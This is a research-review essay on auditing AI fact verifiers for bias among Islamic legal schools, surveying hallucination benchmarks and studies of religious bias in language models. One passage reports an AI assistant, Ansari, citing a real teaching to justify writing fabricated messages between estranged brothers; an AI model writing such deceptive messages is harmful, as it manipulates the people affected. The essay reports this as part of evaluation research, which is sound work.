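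Elmahjub and colleagues gave nine models 718 questions in English, once with worked examples in the prompt and once without. GPT-5 with examples did best, with 68% of its answers correct and 21% flagged as hallucinations. These overall figures weight 13 kinds of task equally, so the five questions that compare schools or jurists together count as much as the 267 that ask whether a book covers a topic, and a single comparison answer can change a model's overall score by 1.5 points.

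Under the strict hallucination rule, a grading model compares each answer with one reference answer, and any answer it scores as incorrect counts as a hallucination. A partly correct answer also counts if it contains invented material. Suppose a question asked only "Is the funeral prayer for an absent person prescribed?" and the reference answer came from a Hanafi book. A model that gave the Shafi'i ruling would be scored as hallucinating, even though a major school holds that position.

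The wording of most kinds of question prevents this, because the model first sees the book's title, author, period and school, and usually a page number. If the book is Hanafi, a Shafi'i ruling is the wrong answer, just as it would be for an attributed claim about the Hanafi school. "Hallucination" is still a misleading name for the error, because the model has confused two real rulings rather than invented one. A developer who wants to reduce such errors needs to know whether the model confused real rulings or invented one.

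Naming the book in the question doesn't help if the reference answer is incomplete. One question asks for Abu Hanifa's conditions for a *salam* contract, in which the buyer pays now for goods delivered later, as given in al-Quduri's Hanafi manual. The reference answer lists six conditions and leaves out the place of delivery. Claude Sonnet 4.5 included it, and the grader treated it as invented.

The condition is real. SeekersGuidance's *What Are the Conditions and Contemporary Applications of a “Salam” Sale?* lists it among seven conditions in the Shafi'i school. It may also be Hanafi, since islam.wiki includes it in al-Quduri's list and IslamicMarkets' *Salam* describes it as agreed by all jurists. An anonymous wiki and a finance website can't settle what al-Quduri's manual contains, but they give good reason to check the page. If al-Quduri lists the place of delivery, the benchmark penalised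 a correct statement of Hanafi law.

The published hallucination rates don't always follow the rule, either. On 17 questions about legal maxims, GPT-5 with worked examples gave four incorrect answers, all of which should count as hallucinations, but its published rate corresponds to one. The rates are therefore a poor way to estimate how often a model invents rulings.

Elmahjub and colleagues mention a school-specific analysis but publish no results by school. They do report how often models accept the false premises in 51 questions, including the 15 that name the wrong school. With worked examples in the prompt, GPT-OSS-120B accepted 44 of the 51, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted four each. A verifier that relied on GPT-OSS-120B's memory might accept many misattributed claims. It would then have low specificity, even if it rarely rejected correct claims about any school.

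### When would memory predict a verifier's errors?

Elmahjub and colleagues argue that weak knowledge of Islamic law also limits models that can search, because a model that doesn't know the law can't reliably write search queries, judge which passages are authentic, or tell a school's main position from a minority one. They did not test this, since none of their models could search.

The argument is plausible for search, especially where a verifier uses a model-written article as its query, but weaker for a judge that already has the decisive passage. Given worked examples, GPT-5 correctly listed a contract's conditions only 47% of the time but explained the reason for a ruling 78% of the time. Although a list of conditions is hard to remember, a judge can easily check it against a page that contains it.

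For poor recall to produce false rejections, the judge has to rely on its memory instead of the passage, and its memory has to be wrong. Suppose it does this for a share *r* of claims and rejects the claim whenever it misremembers the ruling. For all other claims, it reads the passage and makes errors at a rate *e*. If *a* is the share of a school's rulings that the model recalls correctly, then

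FNR = *r* × (1 − *a*) + (1 − *r*) × *e*

If *r* and *e* are the same for both schools, the gap is *r* times the difference in recall. GPT-4o's English scores were 56% and 37%, so a judge with no evidence (*r* = 1) would have a gap of 19 points. If it relied on memory for one claim in ten, the gap would be 1.9 points. The 1.9 figure may be too high, because the 37% counts partly correct answers as failures, and a model with a partly correct memory might still accept the claim. If only fully wrong answers count as failures, the difference in recall is 13 points and the gap is 1.3 points.

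The share *r* could vary by school. A judge probably falls back on memory more often when the passage is unclear, so a school with only terse medieval manuals online could be worse off even if the model knew both schools equally well.

The default choice does matter when the judge ignores the attribution and checks only the ruling. A judge that defaults to "the marriage is invalid" would then reject the correct Hanafi claim about marriage without a guardian and accept the correct claims about the other three schools. However, the shares in IslamicMMLU don't translate directly into acceptance rates, because a model that chooses the Hanbali option might also accept the Maliki and Shafi'i ones, which reach the same result. A clear passage may also override the default, but nobody has measured how often.

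Little evidence shows how well models' results from memory predict the results of systems that search. Such systems can score higher or lower than a model working alone. Elmahjub and colleagues cite an earlier study of American legal research tools in which GPT-4 alone answered 49% of questions accurately. Lexis+ AI, which searches legal texts, reached 65%, and Westlaw's search tool reached 42%.

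The nearest comparison in Islamic law is between Fanar and Fanar-Sadiq, a system that can search Islamic sources. On IslamicMMLU, Fanar-Sadiq scored 2.5 to 4.4 points higher than Fanar for every school, but both scored lowest on Hanafi law and highest on Hanbali law. This could mean that search did not remove weaknesses in recall, or that the Hanafi questions were just harder. The two systems may also differ in other ways, and both were answering questions rather than checking claims.

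### Turning the benchmarks into verifier tests

All three datasets contain rulings with known sources, so an auditor could reuse them to test recognition of support directly.

| Dataset | Correct attributed claims | Evidence to supply | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| FiqhQA | Up to 480 in each language | The source statement in each item | Claims repeat the wording of the evidence |
| IslamicMMLU, default-choice questions | Up to 3,200 | The section of al-Jaziri's book behind each ruling | The questions are not openly available |
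| IslamicLegalBench | Drawn from 271 source questions | The cited page of the book | Only 20% is public, and topics differ between schools |

FiqhQA is the easiest to convert. Each item includes a short statement of what each of the four schools holds, which can serve as the passage in a fixed-evidence test, and a field that records whether they all agree. Items on which they all agree can be used for shared-ruling pairs, and the rest can be used for misattributed controls, as long as the two schools being compared disagree.

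Before using the reference answers, the auditor should split them into separate claims. The Maliki answer on the absentee prayer, for example, contains both the ruling and the reason for it. The claims also need rewording, because GPT-4o wrote the answers from the same statements that would serve as evidence, and a verifier could succeed by matching words. Even after these changes, 120 questions give at most 120 independent comparisons between two schools, enough to detect only a large gap.

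The default-choice questions in IslamicMMLU would allow a larger test, because each has a ruling from every school on the same topic. Abdelaal and colleagues test models on the questions through a leaderboard and have not published them, so an auditor would need their help. Swapping rulings between schools also takes care, because two schools can share a ruling. In the guardian example, the Maliki and Shafi'i schools both hold that the marriage is invalid, so swapping their rulings would produce another correct claim instead of a control.

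IslamicLegalBench is the only one of the three with Shi'i and Zahiri law. Its questions about different schools don't form natural pairs, so the auditor would have to adjust for difficulty. The false-premise questions can serve as controls once rewritten as claims, such as "*Bada'i' al-Sana'i'* is a Maliki work". The *salam* example shows why the auditor should check each reference answer against the full page, since a verifier could otherwise lose a point for correctly finding the place of delivery in al-Quduri's text.

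With any of these datasets, the auditor can also test whether a model's recall of rulings predicts how well it recognizes them in a passage. The model first states each ruling from memory, then judges the matching claim in a separate session with the passage supplied. If its false-negative rate is about the same for rulings it remembered and rulings it got wrong, its recall scores are of little use for predicting how it would treat the schools as a judge. If it wrongly rejects many more of the claims whose rulings it misremembered, it is probably relying on its memory over the passage, although those claims may also be harder to read. The auditor can help separate these two explanations by supplying a passage with an invented ruling for an invented school, which the model cannot have memorized.

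## Audits of how language models treat religions and cultures

Besides recalling a school's law incorrectly, a verifier's judge might have a bias from its training, such as a tendency to describe one group warmly and another warily. Researchers have looked for such biases in the advice, stories and debates that language models write. None of the studies in this section tested a verifier, so their relevance depends on how closely each task resembles verification.

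### Advice on converting, in both directions

Israelsen, Carty and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith*, used the clearest paired design. They told 20 language models that the user had belonged to one religion for life and now felt drawn to another, and asked each model what it thought. They also asked with the two religions reversed. The 14 categories, which included atheists and agnostics, gave 182 ordered pairs and 3,640 answers across the 20 models. GPT-5.4 rated each answer from 1 (strongly discourages the move) to 7 (strongly encourages it).

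For example, Grok 4.20 told a Catholic drawn to Buddhism not to rush and suggested Catholic forms of contemplation instead, an answer that scored 2. It told a Buddhist drawn to Catholicism that the feeling might be what Christians call grace, and that answer scored 7.

For each religion *r*, let *J*ᵣ be the average rating of answers about joining it and *L*ᵣ the average for leaving it. With *R* religions, a model's asymmetry is

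Asymmetry = Σ|*J*ᵣ − *L*ᵣ| ÷ *R*

All 20 models showed some asymmetry, and Grok 4.20 showed the most. Every model favoured joining Catholicism over leaving it, and leaving the Jehovah's Witnesses over joining them. On average, the models also favoured the Bahá'í and Sikh religions and disfavoured atheism and agnosticism.

Other preferences varied by model. Buddhism was nearly even on average, but Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 strongly favoured it while GPT-5.4, Grok 4.20 and two others strongly disfavoured it. The Sunni and Shia averages were also close to even. An auditor who averaged results across several verifiers could likewise miss gaps between schools if the gaps ran in opposite directions in different verifiers.

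Israelsen and colleagues do not call every asymmetry a bias. Some religions don't accept new members, and some ask more of converts or make leaving costly, so a model that warns about these things may be giving good advice. They still conclude that current behaviour is unsatisfactory, but say the ideal behaviour is unclear.

### What reversing the question controls

A simple model of the ratings helps here. Suppose the rating for a move from A to B is

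score(A→B) = *m* + *j*_B + *l*_A + *d*_AB

where *m* is the model's general willingness to encourage conversion, *j*_B its support for joining B, *l*_A its support for leaving A, and *d*_AB an adjustment for how different the two religions are. Since *m* and *d*_AB are the same in both directions, they cancel when the auditor subtracts one rating from the other:

score(A→B) − score(B→A) = (*j*_B − *l*_B) − (*j*_A − *l*_A)

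Discouraging all conversions, or all conversions between very different religions, therefore doesn't create an asymmetry. But *j* and *l* still include real differences between the religions. If one community shuns people who leave and the other doesn't, reversing the question can't show whether a warning is fair or prejudiced.

The measure is also relative. Each answer counts once as joining and once as leaving, so the differences *J*ᵣ − *L*ᵣ add up to zero across the religions. Suppose a model rates every move 4, except that it rates joining one religion 2 and leaving it 6. That religion scores −4, and each of the other 13 scores about +0.31, although the model rates all moves among those 13 the same.

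Random variation can also add to the asymmetry, because absolute values can't cancel out. If ratings varied independently by about one point from answer to answer, a model with no preferences would have an expected asymmetry of about 0.3. Israelsen and colleagues report that the patterns recurred in repeated runs, so noise is unlikely to explain the main findings, but the score still needs a baseline.

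An auditor can't use this design unchanged for a verifier. Advice on conversion has no correct answer, so similar ratings in both directions are a plausible ideal. But a verifier's verdict should change when the schools are swapped, unless both schools share the ruling.

### Counting whether answers mention religion

A model can also leave religious groups out of its answers. Wingate, Carty and colleagues (2026), in *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation*, asked 27 models 150 questions about subjects such as grief, marriage and honesty, but not about religion. Gemini 3.1 Pro judged that only about 8% of the answers mentioned any religion, religious practice or religious leader.

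For comparison, 1,125 American adults rated how strongly they would expect answers to a larger pool of 343 questions to include a religious reference. Their average rating was around "maybe". Their expectations correlated weakly with model behaviour across the pool (0.26, where 1 is a perfect correlation).

The gap between people and models is partly a result of how the questions were selected, because Wingate and colleagues kept the 150 with the greatest mismatch. An auditor who tried 343 rulings and kept the 150 with the largest gaps against one school could make even a fair verifier look biased. The survey also described the questions as ones that might come up between two ordinary people, so it didn't measure what people want from a chatbot.

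The paper gives conflicting accounts of when models leave out religion. Its abstract reports that they mention religion more readily for abstract questions about death and meaning than for practical ones about grief, but its results section reports higher scores for grief than for meaning and purpose. Because a mention of any religion earns full marks, the score doesn't measure whether models favour one religion over another.

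Omission of this kind probably matters little to a verifier's judge, since an attributed claim already names the school. It could matter more for an unattributed claim if a model writes the search query and doesn't direct it to religious sources.

### Advice that follows the user's own faith

*FaithfulBench* (Kadous, Olsen and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a test with correct answers. It has 555 personal dilemmas for seven religious traditions and one secular one. Each dilemma comes with guidance for the judges that cites the tradition's texts and describes faithful advice.

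Five models answered in three conditions. In the first, the model wasn't told the user's tradition. In the second, one line identified the user as a practising member. In the third, the model also received a one-page guide to giving advice in that tradition. After the first answer, the user pushed back, for example by asking the model to skip the religious part. Two language models scored the result from −1 (against the tradition) to +1 (what a wise member would endorse). With six kinds of pressure, this produced 49,950 conversations.

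The table gives average scores after the user pushed back, for five of the eight traditions:

| Tradition | Faith not stated | Faith stated | With guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buddhism | +0.49 | +0.67 | +0.85 |
| Judaism | +0.17 | +0.45 | +0.77 |
| Eastern Christianity | +0.09 | +0.62 | +0.91 |
| Roman Catholicism | −0.02 | +0.36 | +0.74 |
| Sunni Islam | −0.05 | +0.45 | +0.68 |

Comparing traditions down a column is risky because each has its own dilemmas, and Kadous and colleagues acknowledge that the Sunni guidance may be stricter. Comparing conditions along a row is safer because the dilemmas stay the same. Across all eight traditions, the difference between the best and worst averages fell by a little under half, from 0.55 to 0.31, when the model knew the user's faith, and to 0.23 when it also had the guide.

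A model can describe a religion correctly and still get a low score. One user had a weekly work call that clashed with Friday prayer. A model called Inkling correctly explained that the congregational prayer is a distinct obligation, but then treated missing it as a strategic choice for the user. The judges scored this response −1 and −0.5. A fact verifier has to get only the explanation of the obligation right.

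*FaithfulBench* also describes a failed attempt to compare Protestant denominations. Kadous and colleagues first wrote 100 dilemmas covering six denominational families and used a single guide for all of them. The average was +0.79 for Lutheran dilemmas and +0.32 for Methodist ones. They concluded that the test was measuring which denomination the guide resembled, and left the comparison out of the results. An audit of Islamic law would have the same flaw if all its reference labels came from one school's manual.

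To replace these dilemmas, they had a language model answer 50 pastoral questions once for each of seven Protestant traditions, using that tradition's authoritative texts. The concrete advice was the same across traditions for 78% of the questions and differed in substance for 16%. They built the new test from 36 questions on which the traditions agreed. This gives a defensible standard for Protestants in general, but it removes the disagreements that an audit of individual traditions would need.

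### When the judge is a language model too

These three studies use language models to score the answers, so some of the differences they report could come from the scoring models. If GPT-5.4 rates a cautious sentence about Jehovah's Witnesses as more hostile than the same sentence about Catholics, the conversion study will report a difference that isn't in the advice.

Israelsen and colleagues compared GPT-5.4's ratings of 28 answers with those of six people. Its agreement with the human consensus was high, at 0.90 out of 1. But the researchers had chosen four answers for each of the seven ratings, and this wide spread makes agreement look higher than it would on typical answers. Twenty-eight answers are also too few to check GPT-5.4's ratings separately for each of the 14 religions.

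The check found one uneven error, in which GPT-5.4 rated Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers 0.8 points more encouraging than people did. The paper's explanation is that GPT-5.4 saw less encouragement than people did when Gemini suggested combining two faiths, but that would produce the opposite error. In the paper's main example, about a Hindu drawn to the Bahá'í Faith, people gave an average rating of 5.7 and GPT-5.4 gave 7, which is consistent with the overall error but contradicts the explanation.

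The same judge scored every model, so a fixed preference in the judge can't explain why results for Buddhism differed between models. Such a preference may more plausibly have contributed to the results for Catholics and Jehovah's Witnesses, which were consistent across models, but it is unlikely to be the whole cause. People gave an average score of 1.2 to Claude Sonnet 4.6's answer to a Jewish user drawn to the Jehovah's Witnesses, close to GPT-5.4's score of 1.

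GPT-5.4 was also one of the 20 models it judged. In *FaithfulBench*, Gemini 3.6 Flash was likewise both a judge and a tested model. When the user's faith was unstated, the second judge, Claude Opus 4.8, scored Gemini's advice 0.03 lower than Gemini did. Kadous and colleagues call this a small self-favour, but Opus also scored Inkling 0.04 lower than Gemini did, so the difference may be unrelated to self-preference. The two judges' scores correlated at 0.83 overall. No humans scored the conversations as a check.

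An auditor could mask the names of religions before scoring, as with the experts who rate a claim's difficulty, to see whether the names affect the ratings. Such bias is easier to avoid in a verifier audit, because a program can compare the verdict with a human reference label.

### Earlier audits of Muslims and Arab culture

Much of this research goes back to *Persistent Anti-Muslim Bias in Large Language Models* (2021), in which Abid, Farooqi and Zou had GPT-3 continue sentences such as "Two Muslims walked into a". About 66% of the continuations involved violence, compared with 5% to 15% for other religions. They identified violence by keywords, including "shot" and "ax", and counted partial matches, so they could have counted some harmless sentences as violent.

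In *Debiased Large Language Models Still Associate Muslims with Uniquely Violent Acts*, Hemmatian and Varshney (2022) repeated the test on InstructGPT, a successor that OpenAI had tuned to reduce such output. They found few violent continuations and only a weak difference between religions. They also read the violent continuations and found that in 27% of them the people named in the prompt were not the perpetrators, which suggests that the GPT-3 figure may be too high.

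The improvement was partly superficial. In *Muslim-Violence Bias Persists in Debiased GPT Models* (2023), Hemmatian and colleagues replaced the name of each religion with common names of people associated with it, and the rate of violent continuations rose several-fold. ChatGPT showed a much stronger bias than InstructGPT with both kinds of prompt, though its bias was still weaker than GPT-3's when the prompt named the religion. A verifier audit that changes only the word "Maliki" could similarly miss the effect of naming Maliki jurists or books.

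Results for later models depend heavily on the prompt. *Surfacing Subtle Stereotypes* (Saeed, Abdul-Mageed and Shehata, 2025) asked four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, to write debates in seven languages. The models cast Arabs in the "stereotyped" role at least 89% of the time in debates about terrorism and religion. But the prompt required them to give that role to one of five groups, so a model with no preference would have chosen Arabs 20% of the time. The result shows which group the models choose when they must choose one, but it doesn't measure how often they would stereotype Arabs unprompted. *When Personalization Becomes Bias* (2026) cites other work from 2025 that also found language models linking Islam with violence.

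*Having Beer after Prayer?* (Naous, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) is more relevant to verification because some of its tests supplied a text and had a correct answer. The researchers placed Arab and Western names, foods and places in the same Arabic sentences and tested 16 models. In stories, the models described Arab characters as poor more often than Western characters. In reading tasks, most models were better at recognising Western names and places than Arab ones. On a 100-point accuracy score, the difference reached 20 points for places and was around 5 points for people's names.

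The models also labeled the sentiment of sentences. Overall accuracy was almost equal for the two cultures, but nearly all the models had a higher false-negative rate on sentences with Arab names or terms. A verifier could likewise be equally accurate for two schools while making different kinds of errors about them. But these models are now old, and identifying names or sentiment is a different skill from judging whether a passage supports a claim.

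Mohammad and Sheikh (2026), in *MIRAGE*, propose a test that supplies longer evidence. A model reads a case file, such as a loan application, and a set of decision rules, and only the applicant's religion changes between versions. Some tests add recent news about conflict to see whether it affects the response. The results table contains placeholder numbers, so only the design is useful so far. The evidence is also deliberately ambiguous, so no decision is correct.

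Their main measure averages the absolute difference within each pair, and a verifier audit shouldn't copy it. In the invented audit of 400 matched pairs, the verdicts differ in 84 pairs, so this measure would give 21 points, although the gap is 9. If those 84 pairs split evenly, 42 against each school, the gap would be zero but the measure would still give 21.

### How close do these studies come?

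The table compares the studies with what an audit of a verifier needs.

| Study | Verifier tested? | Correct verdict? | Evidence supplied? | Groups within one religion compared? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Israelsen and colleagues | No | No | No | Yes: Sunni and Shia, three Christian groups |
| Wingate and colleagues | No | No, only survey expectations | No | No |
| Kadous and colleagues | No | Partly: guidance on faithful advice | A general guide, in one condition | Yes: three Christian traditions |
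| Abid and colleagues | No | No | No | Hardly: a side test added Catholics |
| Saeed and colleagues | No | No | No | No |
| Naous and colleagues | No | Yes, in the reading tasks | Yes, a sentence | No |
| Mohammad and Sheikh | No | No, ambiguous by design | Yes, in some tasks | No |

None of the studies gives a model evidence that settles a claim and then compares the results across groups within one religion. The conversion study compares Sunni with Shia Islam but supplies no evidence. *FaithfulBench* compares three Christian traditions, but its guides offer general advice, and it uses different dilemmas for each tradition. The other studies that supply a text compare broader groups.

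### Do attitudes in advice carry over to verdicts?

The best argument that these biases carry over to fact verification is that the same models perform both tasks. A verifier's judge is often a general-purpose language model, and any bias against a group that it learned in training is still present when it processes evidence. The results from Naous and colleagues make this more plausible, since the models they tested showed cultural differences in both stories and reading tasks. Some verifiers also use a model to write an imaginary article as a search query, so a bias in writing could affect which passages the judge receives.

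*JaleesBench* (Kadous and Olsen, 2026), a forerunner of *FaithfulBench* for Sunni Islam, found that a model's weakness can persist in a system built around it. The paper compared Gemini 3.5 Flash with Ansari, an Islamic assistant that adds retrieval and special instructions to the same model. When the user insisted on a different answer, Ansari's score fell by 0.60 and Gemini's by 0.59.

But other results in the same study suggest that the system around a model greatly affects its behaviour. When the user's faith was not stated, Ansari scored +0.48 after pressure and Gemini scored −0.26 on the same dilemmas. Adding one instruction not to withdraw sound advice because the user was insistent or hurt raised Ansari's score to +0.84. A verifier's instructions and evidence might change a model's behaviour just as much.

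These attitudes may not carry over to fact verification, which is a narrower task. A verifier doesn't have to recommend a school or decide how strictly someone should follow it, and an attitude is less likely to affect its verdict when the passage is clear. A model can also show a negative attitude toward a group and still describe it accurately. GPT-5.4 discouraged a Protestant from joining the Jehovah's Witnesses, but the same answer listed the doctrines on which the two differ, such as the Trinity.

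The *FaithfulBench* results support the same conclusion, because differences between traditions shrank when the models knew the user's faith and had a guide. A fixed-evidence test of attributed claims gives the judge similar help. Israelsen and colleagues also suspect that much of the asymmetry comes from how developers tune models after initial training. If that tuning mainly affects how models give personal advice, it may have little effect on verification.

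Even with supplied text, a judge can find a genuine passage and apply it too broadly. In one *JaleesBench* dilemma, a user wanted to reconcile two brothers by inventing kind words from each. Ansari retrieved a real teaching that allows some untruths to make peace, and used it to justify writing the false messages. Gemini, given only a one-page guide, refused to write them.

If attitudes do carry over, the gap might depend on the kind of ruling. A model that associates a school with harshness could reject correct claims about its lenient rulings and accept false claims about severe ones. Its false-negative rate might then look normal in an audit that mixed lenient and severe rulings. The auditor could have readers mark each ruling as lenient or severe, without seeing the school's name, and report the gap for each kind.

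### Testing for carry-over across models

A direct test would measure advice and verification in the same models. For advice, the auditor could adapt the conversion question so that the user has followed the Maliki school for life and now feels drawn to the Hanafi school, or the reverse. People would rate the answers. For verification, each model would judge matched claims about the two schools, using supplied passages that settle each claim. If attitudes carry over from advice to verification, models that favour the Hanafi school in their advice should wrongly reject more Maliki claims.

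With 20 independent models, a correlation must be at least 0.44 to be significant at the 5% level. Measurement error makes this harder to reach:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of advice score × reliability of gap)

Reliability is the share of the measured variation between models that reflects true differences. Suppose the models' true gaps have a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. The audit of 400 pairs in the earlier example had a standard error of about 2.25 points, so the reliability of the gap is 3² ÷ (3² + 2.25²), or 0.64. If the advice score has a reliability of 0.9, a true correlation of 0.6 would appear as about 0.46, and the study would fail to detect it nearly half the time. Using 2,000 pairs per model would raise the expected correlation to 0.54.

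Twenty models may also provide less information than it seems, because those in the conversion study came from eight families, and models from one developer probably share training data and methods. If each family counted as one case, the correlation would have to exceed about 0.7 to be statistically significant. A weak correlation in such a study would be poor evidence that attitudes don't carry over.

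A correlation could also arise because less capable models do worse at both tasks. Comparing all four schools within each model would help rule this out. If attitudes carry over, a model should reject correct claims least often for the schools it favours in its advice. The auditor should run the claims with and without evidence, since a link that appears only without evidence would matter little for a verifier that retrieves good passages.

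An experiment could test the cause more directly. The auditor would give one model an instruction that makes its advice more favourable to the Maliki school, confirm that the advice has changed, and then have the model judge the claims under the same instruction. If the model wrongly rejects fewer Maliki claims than it did without the instruction, the auditor should check whether it also accepts more false ones, because the instruction may simply have made it more lenient towards any claim labelled Maliki.
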